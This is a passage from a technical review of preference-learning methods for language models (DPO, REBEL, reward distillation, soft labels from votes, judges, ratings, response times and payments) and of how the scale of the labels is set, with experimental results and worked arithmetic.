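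A second test, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared DPO and REBEL on the same data. The researchers sampled five responses per prompt, paired the best with the worst according to a reward model, and trained one policy with DPO and another with a single round of REBEL. After a correction for response length, REBEL's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, was 48.3% and DPO's was 44.9%. Without the correction, the rates were 41.8% and 41.6%. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, REBEL scored 34.5 and DPO 34.0. Two further rounds lowered REBEL's Arena-Hard score to 30.0, which Gao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Pairing the best response with the worst may have helped DPO, since it removes most of the pairs with similar rewards, where a binary label exaggerates the difference.

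### Image generators

Diffusion models produce an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of many steps. The regression needs the probability of each response, but for a finished image this is an intractable integral over all the noise sequences that could have led to it. Deng and colleagues instead use the probability of the whole sequence of steps. Each step is a draw from a normal distribution, so the sequence's log-probability is an easily computed sum of squared distances. The objective for sequences is a lower bound on the one for images, and its optimum has the same exponential form.

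The plain regression was unstable. With the prompt "A painting of a deer", the images degenerated into noise during training. To fix this, the method borrows from PPO. At each denoising step, it clips the change in log-probability since the last copy of the policy and trains on the larger of the clipped and unclipped losses. This removes the incentive to move the policy far from the copy before the next batch of images.

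The main baseline was DDPO, which applies PPO-style reinforcement learning to diffusion models. All runs started from Stable Diffusion v1.4. On 45 prompts, PRDP averaged 0.347 and DDPO 0.340 on the reward model HPSv2, up from 0.286 before training. With more than 100,000 prompts, DDPO scored below the untrained model. On unseen photo prompts, PRDP scored 0.316, the untrained model 0.275 and DDPO 0.209. Because HPSv2 supplied both the training labels and these scores, the scores show only that the regression reliably optimises its reward. The sample images are the main evidence that quality also improved.

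Deng and colleagues also compared fresh and fixed images at an equal budget of 51,200 scored images. Training on fresh images matched the final result of training on fixed ones after about 10 of its 100 epochs and then kept improving. This agrees with the role of coverage in the theory, because the untrained model produces few images like those a well-trained policy would produce.

Some newer methods for diffusion models still use regression, but without pairs. *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-Based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) analyses three of them: DiffusionNFT, FlowAWR and RAM. Their regression target is the direction in which the model should move a noisy image, adjusted according to the reward of the finished image, so they have no label for a reward difference. They also avoid storing the full sequence of denoising steps.

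### Reward distillation and its pessimistic version

The equivalence theorem of Fisch and colleagues (see the first section for its conditions) has a short proof. The optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective matches every label exactly, so its loss is zero. Any other policy with zero loss has the same log-ratio differences on every pair. If the pairs cover all responses, the two policies can differ only by a constant factor, which is 1 because probabilities add up to 1.

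Like IPO's target, a finite difference in reward model scores avoids DPO's tendency to push the losing response's probability toward zero. On a single pair, however, it still determines only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities.

This approach depends on one reward model, which may be wrong. The pessimistic version uses a set of plausible reward models and looks for the policy that does best in its worst case. For each model, it subtracts the reference policy's average reward from the policy's own. The policy's value is the smallest of these differences minus the usual KL penalty. Measuring rewards relative to the reference policy cancels constant offsets. Otherwise, a model that scored everything 100 points lower than the others would always be the worst case.

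The set of reward models needs to be chosen carefully, because a small one may contain no good approximation to the true reward. With a very large set, any change to the policy will be penalised by at least one model, so the policy stays at the reference.

Optimising the worst case directly would be awkward, so Fisch and colleagues give a shortcut in their Theorem 2. Each reward model in the set has its own optimal policy, and the pessimistic solution is whichever of these policies has the smallest KL(reference, policy). This is the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, so it averages over the reference policy's responses and becomes large when the policy gives very low probability to responses the reference often produces.

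The theorem does not hold for an arbitrary list of reward models. Its proof swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which requires the set of models to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose there are two equally likely responses, A and B, and beta is 1. One reward model scores A at 1 and B at −1, and the other does the reverse. The theorem would select a policy that gives 88% to A or to B. Under the second model, the policy that favors A has an expected reward of −0.76 and incurs a KL penalty of 0.33, for a value of −1.09. The reference policy has a value of 0 and is the true solution. Adding every weighted average of the two models makes the theorem hold, because the equal average scores A and B equally and its optimal policy is the reference.

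For training, Fisch and colleagues relax the problem to a loss with two terms:

smallest distillation loss over the reward models + γ × KL(reference, policy).

In practice they find the smallest loss separately for each small batch of examples. The second term is useful even with a single reward model, where it amounts to pessimism over all reward models whose reward differences are close to that model's on average. This set is convex, so the problem with Theorem 2 does not arise.

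The second term also helps with poor coverage. In the earlier example, the only training pair is A against B, with a label of 1, and a policy that gives 99% to the worst response, C, has zero loss. If the reference policy is uniform, KL(reference, policy) is 2.5 for that policy. Among the policies that fit the label, the one with the smallest KL, 0.08, gives A 49%, B 18% and C 33%. With a very small γ, training would therefore leave C at its reference probability of 33%, which is much closer to the correct 9% than 99% is.

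Adding the same term to the DPO loss gives a pessimistic DPO, which needs no reward model.

### Experiments on biased and unbiased preferences

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on TL;DR after deliberately introducing a bias toward long or short summaries. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the human preferences and used it to relabel every pair, so they could later score the policies against the same standard. After relabelling, the longer summary (one with at least 10% more tokens) won in 61% of cases. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the time.

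Every label in these sets is correct according to the oracle, but the selection makes length look better or worse than it is under the oracle. The experiment therefore tests robustness to a skewed sample rather than to flipped labels.

All policies and reward models started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. The researchers compared six methods:

- DPO and IPO, trained directly on the preferences.
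- Distillation from one reward model, trained on the same biased set as the policy.
- The same distillation with the pessimistic term.
- Pessimistic distillation from five reward models. Each model trained on a different subsample of the biased set, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time.
- Pessimistic DPO.

They tuned each method's penalty strength separately for every training set and measured the average oracle reward relative to the policy before preference training.

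All the methods improved on that starting policy. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every form of distillation beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the five-model version was generally the best. This case is harder because the oracle itself tends to favor longer summaries. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best and significantly beat both baselines. Pessimistic DPO had no advantage over the distillation methods, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the reward model's labels rather than the extra penalty.

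The ensemble succeeded because it included reward models free of the length bias in the training data. When that data favoured short summaries, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one trained on a subsample that favoured long ones, and vice versa. Including such models required knowing that the bias concerned length and building the subsamples accordingly. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run brought no gain. The design may also overstate the benefits of distillation in general, since the oracle is itself a reward model and another reward model is well suited to imitating it.

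The unbiased test used Anthropic's Helpfulness data, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-model distillation against the starting policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Single-model distillation against the starting policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the starting policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Five-model distillation against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
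| Single-model distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Fisch and colleagues describe the gains as modest but consistent. With a single reward model, distillation exactly ties DPO in the direct comparison, so the evidence for distillation comes mainly from the biased data.

### A reward model fitted to the same labels

The reward model learned from the same binary preferences that DPO would have used, so subtracting its scores cannot add information about what people prefer beyond what those preferences and the model's earlier training contain. The resulting labels can also be extreme. On pairs that share no responses, training pushes a sufficiently flexible reward model to widen every gap toward infinity, just as it does a DPO policy. The scores stay finite, but a gap of 20 at beta = 1 still makes the loser about 500 million times less likely relative to the winner.

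One reason to use a reward model is that it is easier to control than a DPO policy. Developers can stop its training early, limit its size, or check its accuracy on held-out pairs before any policy learns from it. Fisch and colleagues regard this control as the main attraction. A DPO policy has to learn preferences and generate good text with the same parameters, so a restriction that helps with one task may harm the other.

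Another advantage of a reward model is that it pools votes across pairs. Suppose 100 pairs all compare a polite reply with a curt one, each pair has one vote, and the polite reply wins 80 times. Taken separately, the votes correspond to infinite reward differences, 80 in one direction and 20 in the other. A reward model whose only input is politeness has to give every pair the same gap, and its logistic loss is lowest when that gap is log 4, or about 1.39. The 20 dissenting votes therefore help determine how strong the fitted preference is. DPO policies also pool votes, because their parameters are shared across prompts, so the difference is one of degree. Fisch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which separately trained reward models were more accurate on new data than the rewards implied by DPO policies.

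The remaining part of the reply is ensembles, whose value depends on how their members differ. Pooling and averaging reduce errors that vary at random from one label or model to the next, but they do little about bias that all the raters share. If all the raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, every reward model trained on their votes will score confident answers higher, and the models will agree on wrong labels. The TL;DR experiment avoided this problem only by constructing models with known, opposite biases. A later section covers how such errors affect the finished policy.

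The objection is much weaker when the reward model is trained on better data than the policy's training pairs. For example, it might be trained on carefully annotated comparisons and then used to score a much larger pool of unlabelled responses. However, that pool may contain kinds of text on which the reward model is unreliable.

### Use in released models

NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 340B model this way. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA trained the reward model on about 10,000 human-annotated examples and used 300,000 preference pairs, most of them synthetic, in the final stage of policy training.

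The developers began with DPO on 160,000 examples. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell as the gap between them grew, and with longer training, an improvement on one benchmark usually came with a decline on another. Many rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, yet DPO was training the model to unlearn them. Adding a loss term that raised the probability of the chosen responses helped with these problems.

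They then switched to a method which they call reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), and which NVIDIA researchers later developed into a general framework. Its label is the difference between the reward model's scores, multiplied by a scale factor that they set to 1. The loss converts the label and the implicit reward difference into probabilities with the logistic function and takes the KL divergence between the two. Apart from a constant, this is cross-entropy with a soft label. Like the squared error, it is smallest when the implicit difference equals the label.

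The developers ran RPO in rounds, as in REBEL. They ran three, each using the previous round's final policy as its starting point and reference. RPO used a prepared preference dataset, which REBEL does not do by default. The first round improved the model on all their tasks, and further rounds continued to help. The third produced the released model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. Because RPO followed DPO and came with new data, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the labels and how much from additional training.

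Gao and colleagues have also released REBEL-trained models on Hugging Face. These are much smaller research models, such as versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

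## Turning ratings, votes and judge probabilities into labels

A developer can also build labels without a reward model, from judgments that already contain some measure of how strong the preference is, such as a four-to-one vote, a rating of 9 against 6, or a judge model's 70% confidence. Each kind of judgment needs a rule to convert it into a label, and each rule depends on an assumption about the people or model that made the judgment.

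### Log-odds and their instability

The log-odds formula from the first section, L = log[p/(1 − p)], converts a soft label p into a real-valued one. A soft label of 0.5 gives 0, 0.6 gives 0.41 and 0.9 gives 2.20. Swapping the responses turns p into 1 − p, which flips the sign of L as the sign rule requires.

Small errors in a soft label p cause large errors in L when p is near 0 or 1. Soft labels of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 give L values of 2.94, 4.60 and 6.91. A small error in p changes L by about the error divided by p(1 − p), so an error of 0.01 changes L by 0.04 at p = 0.5 and by about 0.2 at p = 0.95. At p = 0.99, the same error can lower L to 3.89 or raise it to infinity. Few sources of soft labels are accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, yet under squared error the step from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.91. Clipping extreme values reduces the problem but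 has a drawback, which the next section covers.

The order of averaging and converting also matters. Suppose two judgments of one pair are 0.5 and 0.9. Their average is 0.7, which converts to log-odds of 0.85, but converting each one first gives 0 and 2.20, which average 1.10. Cross-entropy on the soft labels fits 0.85, while squared error on the converted labels fits 1.10. If the judgments are noisy but right on average as probabilities, converting each one before averaging will usually exaggerate the reward difference.

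### Votes among raters

The simplest soft label is the share of raters who chose the first response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats this share as an estimate of the true preference probability. The estimate is poor when there are few raters, and a unanimous vote gives an infinite target for the reward difference.

Add-one smoothing avoids the infinity by adding one imaginary vote to each side. If k of n raters choose y1, the soft label becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), and

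L = log[(k + 1)/(n − k + 1)].

| Votes for y1 | Label from the raw share | Smoothed share | Smoothed label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 0.667 | 0.69 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.600 | 0.41 |
| 3 of 3 | infinite | 0.800 | 1.39 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 0.917 | 2.40 |
| 20 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.656 | 0.65 |

With smoothing, ten unanimous votes produce a label of larger magnitude than three do. If each pair has only one vote, every label is 0.69 or −0.69, so the regression is IPO with a different constant, and smoothing adds no information about the strength of the preference.

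Smoothing also shrinks the labels. If 80% of all raters prefer y1, the correct label is 1.39, but the smoothed label from three raters averages 0.82 over repeated draws. If 95% prefer it, the correct label is 2.94 and the smoothed label averages 1.24. Squared error fits the average label, so the policy learns too small a gap. The shrinkage is largest where the true preference is strongest, and only more raters per pair can correct it.

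### Two meanings of 0.6

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, and each would make the same choice every time. Suppose also that, given two conflicting answers to a factual question, every rater is 60% confident that the first is correct. Both pairs have a soft label of 0.6 and a log-odds label of 0.41.

In the first case, people disagree, and further checking wouldn't change the split. The two camps have reward differences of opposite sign, and the sizes can't be inferred from the votes. If the blunt reply is better by 0.5 for the majority and worse by 5 for the minority, the average reward difference is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.7, which favors the gentle reply. In the second case, the raters are uncertain about one fact, and looking it up would move the label close to 0 or 1. If a correct answer is worth 10 more than a wrong one, the expected difference is 0.6 ×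 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. 0.41 is right when the responses are close in quality and raters make random errors of the size that Bradley-Terry assumes.

The first case seems to be common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in human preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from underspecified tasks or response style, not simple noise. A single vote share, such as 0.6, can't distinguish these pairs from near-ties, but a developer who has the individual votes can at least separate them, for example by checking whether the same raters are on the same side each time.

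### The probability of an AI judge

A judge model can produce a soft label from a single query. The developer shows it both responses, asks which is better, and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "1" and "2". The soft label p is the first probability divided by the sum of the two.

Judges often favor a response because of its position. Suppose a judge gives y1 a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, which average 1.30. If coming first raises the log-odds by a fixed amount, here 0.90, and coming second lowers them by the same amount, the average removes the effect exactly. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.75 and a label of 1.10. Averaging over both orders also enforces the sign rule, which a judge would otherwise break.

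A harder problem is that p measures the judge's confidence in its verdict rather than how much better one reply is. A judge may be 99% sure that removing a typo improves a reply, which gives a label of 4.60, and only 70% sure that one of two medical answers contains a serious error, which gives a label of 0.85. The probability also may not match the share of people who would agree with the verdict. A developer can check the match on pairs with human votes and rescale the log-odds if the judge is overconfident. But Zhang and colleagues found that evaluation by AI judges, like standard reward modelling, fails to account for divided opinion.

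### Gaps between ratings

When each response has its own rating, the natural label is

L = γ × (rating of y1 − rating of y2).

These labels are additive, like differences between reward model scores: the label for A over B plus the label for B over C equals the label for A over C. The constant γ is the number of log-odds units per rating point, and it can't be determined from the ratings alone.

In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) turn this label into a soft target, σ(L), and train DPO with cross-entropy against it. In their example, rating gaps of 9 and 3 become targets of 0.95 and 0.7, which correspond to labels of 2.94 and 0.85. They chose γ by accuracy on validation data.

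Gemma models were trained on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 10. In SHP, which consists of replies to Reddit posts, each reply's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The table gives scores on MT-bench, a chat benchmark on which GPT-4 rates answers out of 10.

| Data and model size | Before preference training | DPO | Margin matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
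| UltraFeedback, 2B | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| UltraFeedback, 7B | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| SHP, 2B | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| SHP, 7B | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The UltraFeedback gains are small for a benchmark of 160 questions. The SHP gains are larger, and DPO made the 7B model worse there. Much of that loss came from near-ties. When Kim and colleagues kept only the 57% of SHP pairs with score gaps above 5, DPO reached 7.08. Label smoothing, which softens every label equally, scored 7.12 on UltraFeedback, which was no improvement, so the benefit there depends on labels that vary between pairs. Margin matching also cut the 7B model's calibration error (the average gap between predicted preference probabilities and actual accuracy) from 0.198 to 0.097.

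A rater may give two excellent answers a 10 even though one is clearly better. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels the rater's general generosity but not a habit of using a wider or narrower part of the scale. Reddit scores grow with the audience, so a lead of 50 votes means less in a large forum than in a small one.

### Scales for "how much better"

Raters can also grade the comparison itself, with options such as "better" and "slightly better". Developers often waste this information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

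To fix this, Liu and colleagues define the levels as vote shares in the instructions to raters. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population prefers the response, which gives a label of 1.10. The method assumes that raters' answers to each pair average out to the true share. For example, if the true share is 0.8 and the options are 0, 0.5 and 1, then 40% of raters could report a tie and 60% "better". The top level still has infinite log-odds, so Liu and colleagues train with cross-entropy on the soft labels instead of converting individual answers to log-odds.

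They tested this with simulated raters, using a 27-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true shares. A small Llama reward model trained on binary answers scored 76.7% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response. Training on three-level answers raised the score to 80.2%, five-level answers to 81.0%, and the exact shares to 81.9%. The simulated answers satisfied the averaging assumption by construction, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can tell a 75% preference from a 90% one.

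Ties are also useful, since a tie is a label of zero. In a training set of fixed size, replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties cut the same Llama model's cross-entropy against the true shares from 1.04 to 0.33. Its RewardBench accuracy barely changed, going from 76.6% to 76.7%, so the ties mainly corrected the sizes of the reward differences. Training only on ties reduced accuracy to 44%.

### Strength as an offset

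Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the DPO loss and shift it. With z as the winner's implicit reward difference, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−(z − offset))).

The loss has a slope of −0.5 at z = offset, the same as DPO's slope at the start of training, and it keeps falling beyond that point. The offset is therefore a soft minimum for the gap, unlike a regression label, which is an exact target.

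In their main experiments the offset is the logarithm of the difference between two scores. Substituting log g for the offset, where g is the score difference, simplifies the loss to

log(1 + g × e^(−z)).

A score difference of 1 gives ordinary DPO. At the start of training, the slope is −g/(1 + g), where g is the score difference, so a difference of 2 gives −0.67 and a difference of 0.1 gives −0.09. Differences below 1 have negative offsets. For classifier scores that never differ by more than 2, the main effect is to give weak preferences less influence than they have in DPO.

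Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, scored by a sentiment classifier. They trained at many values of beta and kept the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all of these runs used the offset, and with 7,500 pairs 66% did. In a second task, reducing toxicity, DPO had almost no effect with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while the offset version cut toxicity nearly in half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods performed similarly.

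The summarisation experiment used human ratings on a seven-point scale. With GPT-4 as judge, the offset model's summaries beat DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of cases at five sampling temperatures. With 100 test prompts, the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from an even split. In the sentiment task, the offset model reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL of 0.4 when the offset used the logarithm of the difference, but needed a KL of about 1 when it used the raw difference.

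A later rerun was less favorable to both methods. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people recorded the strength of each preference. A reward model judged the responses to 800 prompts. The offset method won 52.8% of comparisons with DPO (95% interval 49.4 to 56.2), and margin matching won 45.8% (42.4 to 49.2). The researchers were testing a competing method, used one random seed and did not fully retune the baselines. Even so, strength labels do not seem to help reliably without tuning.

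### Comparing two preferences

Raters may find it easier to decide which of two preferences is stronger than to rate the strength of either numerically. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on such judgments. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D). The method uses the policy's implicit reward difference for C and D as the offset for A and B. It holds the offset fixed during each update, because otherwise training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Clipping and a slowly updated copy of the policy keep the offsets stable.

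In the first test, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback and derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback's scores. In the second, they used 5,000 preferences and had GPT-4.1 make the comparisons. Its comparisons matched the order of the score gaps 75.4% of the time. The table shows how often UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, scored each policy's response above a DPO policy's.

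| Offset | Full data, comparisons from scores | 5,000 preferences, comparisons by GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Score difference | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Gap of a weaker preference | 62.4% | 62.2% |

The margins of error are 1 to 2 points, so the lead over the score difference is clear only in the second test. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the second test gave 11.1% against 10.4% after correcting for length, a difference within the margin of error.

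These figures are for preferences paired at random. With random pairing, strong preferences win most of their comparisons. Each comparison updates the policy only on the stronger preference, so the method also gives strong preferences more weight. Chittepu and colleagues tried representing every preference equally by matching each one with two weaker ones. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 71% to 80%, but the win rate fell to 57.8%. The accuracy gain remained when they replaced the comparisons with random answers, so it probably came from the sampling, not the judgments.

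Comparisons of this kind don't determine the scale of the labels, since doubling every gap changes none of the answers. Both tests used scores or answers from AI models, so it is unclear how well human raters would do.

### Response times

People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence moves at random around a steady drift until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the boundary determines the choice. Let the drift be the reward difference d. With boundaries at +1/2 and −1/2, as in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the probability of choosing y1 is σ(d), exactly as in Bradley-Terry, and the average time is tanh(d/2)/(2d). The average choice is tanh(d/2), like the average of IPO's labels of +1 and −1. Therefore

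d = average choice/(2 × average time).

Response times are most useful where votes are least informative. Between reward differences of 4 and 8, the average choice barely changes, but the average time falls by about half, from 0.120 to 0.062. Consistent with this, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that, for linear rewards, the error of learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times reduces this growth to polynomial.

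In practice, long texts take longer to read and some raters are slow. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore use only the order of the times, and only within groups such as the comparisons made by one rater. Take two comparisons from one group, with predicted reward differences s1 for the faster choice and s2 for the slower one. Training maximises

e^s1/(e^s1 + e^s2 + 1) × e^s2/(e^s2 + 1).

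The first factor is large when s1 exceeds both s2 and zero, and the second is large when s2 exceeds zero. With a single comparison, the expression reduces to σ(s), the Bradley-Terry probability. The result is a reward model whose score differences can serve as labels. Any other signal of strength can replace time.

On synthetic data with simulated raters of different speeds, ResponseRank matched a Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair from 227 crowdworkers, and tested them on RewardBench 2. Ranking pairs by agreement among the four annotators improved accuracy by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry. Ranking them by the raters' own statements of strength, "slight" or "clear", added 0.6 points, which was not significant (p = 0.41). Response times did poorly. The researchers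 suspect that the extra questions MultiPref's raters had to answer, including written justifications, obscured the link between time and strength. For existing datasets, a few votes per pair look like a better source of labels than response times.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that ordinal data, which record only which response is better, cannot settle trade-offs between prompts. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better wording on two others. A developer who cares most about safety prefers A, and one who cares most about wording prefers B. Both agree on which response is better for each prompt, so their datasets are identical. Given only these data, an algorithm must choose the same model for both developers and will be wrong for one of them, so no ordinal algorithm can find the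 preferred model in every case.

If a policy could improve on every prompt independently, the order of the responses would be enough to find the best one for each prompt. In practice, training involves trade-offs between prompts, because they share parameters and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation pairs during a DPO run, 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with.

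Their alternative is cardinal data, which record the size of each improvement. They asked labelers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's preference data. Labelers reported that each judgment took 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. Money has a meaningful zero and equal steps, which rating scales lack. To put labelers on a common scale, they divided each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. The scaled amount is the label in the usual regression.

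The labelers stated hypothetical payments and did not actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that hypothetical and real payments are often similar, but that evidence concerns other goods. Agreement between labelers was about 67% on a small shared set, and each training pair had only one labeler. The theorem also concerns the developer's preferences, not the labelers'. The amount a labeler would pay for a better medical answer may not reflect its value to a patient.

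They ran three comparisons with DPO:

- Labelers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which whole model they preferred. Training on payments picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%.
- With simulated labels from a reward model, a Mistral 7B policy trained on score differences earned 50% more reward than one trained with DPO on the signs of those differences.
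- With the real payments, the same base model won 5.9% of Arena-Hard comparisons, against 3.8% for DPO. On held-out pairs, its implicit rewards favored the preferred response 51.6% of the time, against 51.1%. When the researchers weighted pairs by payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%.

The first comparison tests the theory most directly, though it involved only one adjustable parameter and no language model training. In the third comparison, both methods barely beat chance on unweighted pairs. But the weighted result fits the prediction that payments shift effort toward important prompts, and so does DPO's 66.7% to 55.6% lead on pairs that differed mainly in style.

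### Whether noisy choices already contain strength

The theorem assumes that every recorded choice matches the true order, but real choices are noisy, and a defender of binary data can argue that the noise carries information about preference strength. Under Bradley-Terry, a developer with a reward difference of 0.2 would choose the better response 55% of the time, and one with a difference of 5 would choose it 99.3% of the time. Their datasets would therefore differ, and with enough votes, the reward differences could be estimated from how often each response was chosen.

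Whitfill and Slocum answer with two improvements that nearly everyone would choose, the correction of an obvious typo and the removal of dangerous medical advice. The vote shares are almost equal, but the stakes are not. Khorasani and colleagues give the general form of the problem. If each prompt has its own noise scale, the probability of choosing y1 is

σ(reward difference/noise scale).

A reward difference of 0.2 with a noise scale of 0.04 and a difference of 100 with a scale of 20 both give a 99.3% probability of preferring the higher-reward response. Votes identify only the ratio of reward difference to noise scale, so they reveal relative strengths across prompts only if the noise scale is the same everywhere. *MixDPO* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that use one fixed beta in the choice model, because this treats every annotation as equally decisive. The Bradley-Terry reply therefore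 works for responses to a single prompt, or for prompts that raters find about equally clear, but not for the trade-off the theorem was about, between safety on one prompt and style on another.

Some of Whitfill and Slocum's other arguments against Bradley-Terry are weaker. They note that most datasets have one vote per pair, too few to estimate a share, but a model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs. They also observe that the payments have a more peaked distribution than the logistic curve, but Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise only in repeated choices on one pair and does not restrict how reward differences vary between pairs. Their better evidence is that a policy trained on payments predicted held-out payments with a squared error 56% lower than one trained on choices. Training on the quantity being predicted gives an advantage, but payments that were pure noise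 would not have produced such a gap.

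## Setting the scale of the labels and the loss that compares them

Payments, rating gaps and reward model scores are in different units, and training fits the implicit reward difference to whatever number the developer supplies. The developer therefore has to choose a scale for the labels and a loss that determines how much each mismatch counts.

### Label scale and beta

If the developer multiplies every label by a constant c, the squared loss for a pair becomes

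(beta × h − c × L)² = c² × ((beta/c) × h − L)².

Multiplying the loss by c² doesn't move its minimum, so tripling every label leads to the same policy as dividing beta by three. Only the ratio of label to beta, L/beta, matters, because it is the target for the log-ratio difference h. A label of 2 with beta at 0.1 gives a target of 20, as does a label of 20 with beta at 1.

Values of beta from different papers are comparable only after this conversion. *Generalized Preference Optimization* writes IPO with a label of 1, while *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a label of 1/2. Copying a beta of 0.1 from the first formula to the second halves the target for h from 10 to 5.

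The equivalence holds for the optimum but not for the training steps that lead to it, because the factor c² also multiplies the gradient. With plain gradient descent, tripling the labels acts like dividing beta by three and raising the learning rate ninefold. Adam and similar optimisers cancel most of the effect of the larger gradient. If the loss has a second term, such as the pessimistic penalty in reward distillation, the developer has to rescale that term as well.

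### Scores with arbitrary units

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss gives scores in log-odds, while one trained to predict ratings gives scores in rating points, a unit that can have any size. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues used an NVIDIA reward model as the judge, one policy outscored its starting model on 94% of prompts, although its average score was only 0.49 higher. If these scores were log-odds, a gap of 0.49 would mean a preference of 62%.

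Multiplying every label by one constant can correct the unit for a whole dataset, and beta can absorb that constant. Standardising also subtracts the mean score, but this doesn't change the labels because the mean cancels from every difference.

A single constant is not enough if the scale varies by prompt. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 on one prompt and from 0 to 10 on another, even though the best response is better than the worst by the same amount on both. At beta = 1, training raises the odds of the best response over the worst by a factor of 2.7 on the first prompt and 22,000 on the second. Raising beta to 10 lowers the second factor to 2.7, but it also lowers the first to 1.1, so the policy learns almost nothing on the first prompt.

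Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, as Mao and colleagues do, solves this problem by giving each prompt its own beta. But it also magnifies near-ties and removes real differences in spread between prompts. Scores for answers to a question about drug doses should have a wider spread than scores for limericks, because a bad answer about doses does more harm.

Clipping replaces any label above a cap with the cap. This limits the effect of an erroneously extreme label, but it also gives a disastrous response the same label as a poor one when both exceed the cap. With a cap of 4 and beta at 1, a label of 10 reduces the loser's odds by a factor of 55 instead of 22,000. Clipping also breaks additivity, so it can distort the fitted gaps even for pairs below the cap. Capping the scores before subtracting them keeps the labels additive but still compresses gaps near the ends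 of the range.

A fixed margin, as in IPO, gives every pair the same target. This avoids the problem of units but discards all information about how strong each preference is. Adaptive margins, covered below, vary the target from pair to pair without an outside score.

### NVIDIA's general loss

Sun, Zhang and colleagues extend the reward-aware loss that NVIDIA used for Nemotron-4 340B into a general framework. The loss for a pair is

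D[beta × h, eta × (r(y1) − r(y2))].

Here r is the reward model's score, eta is a scale factor, and D is a measure of the distance between two numbers. The label L is eta times the score difference. The framework has two main distances:

- Squared distance: ½ × (beta × h − L)²
- KL distance: σ(L) × log[σ(L)/σ(beta × h)] + (1 − σ(L)) × log[(1 − σ(L))/(1 − σ(beta × h))]

The KL distance, which compares the two implied preference probabilities, is the original Nemotron-4 loss.

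Several existing methods are special cases, with the winner as the first response:

| Method | Distance | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | KL | Infinite |
| DPO with label smoothing, soft label c | KL | log[c/(1 − c)], or 2.20 for c = 0.9 |
| IPO | Squared | 1/2 |
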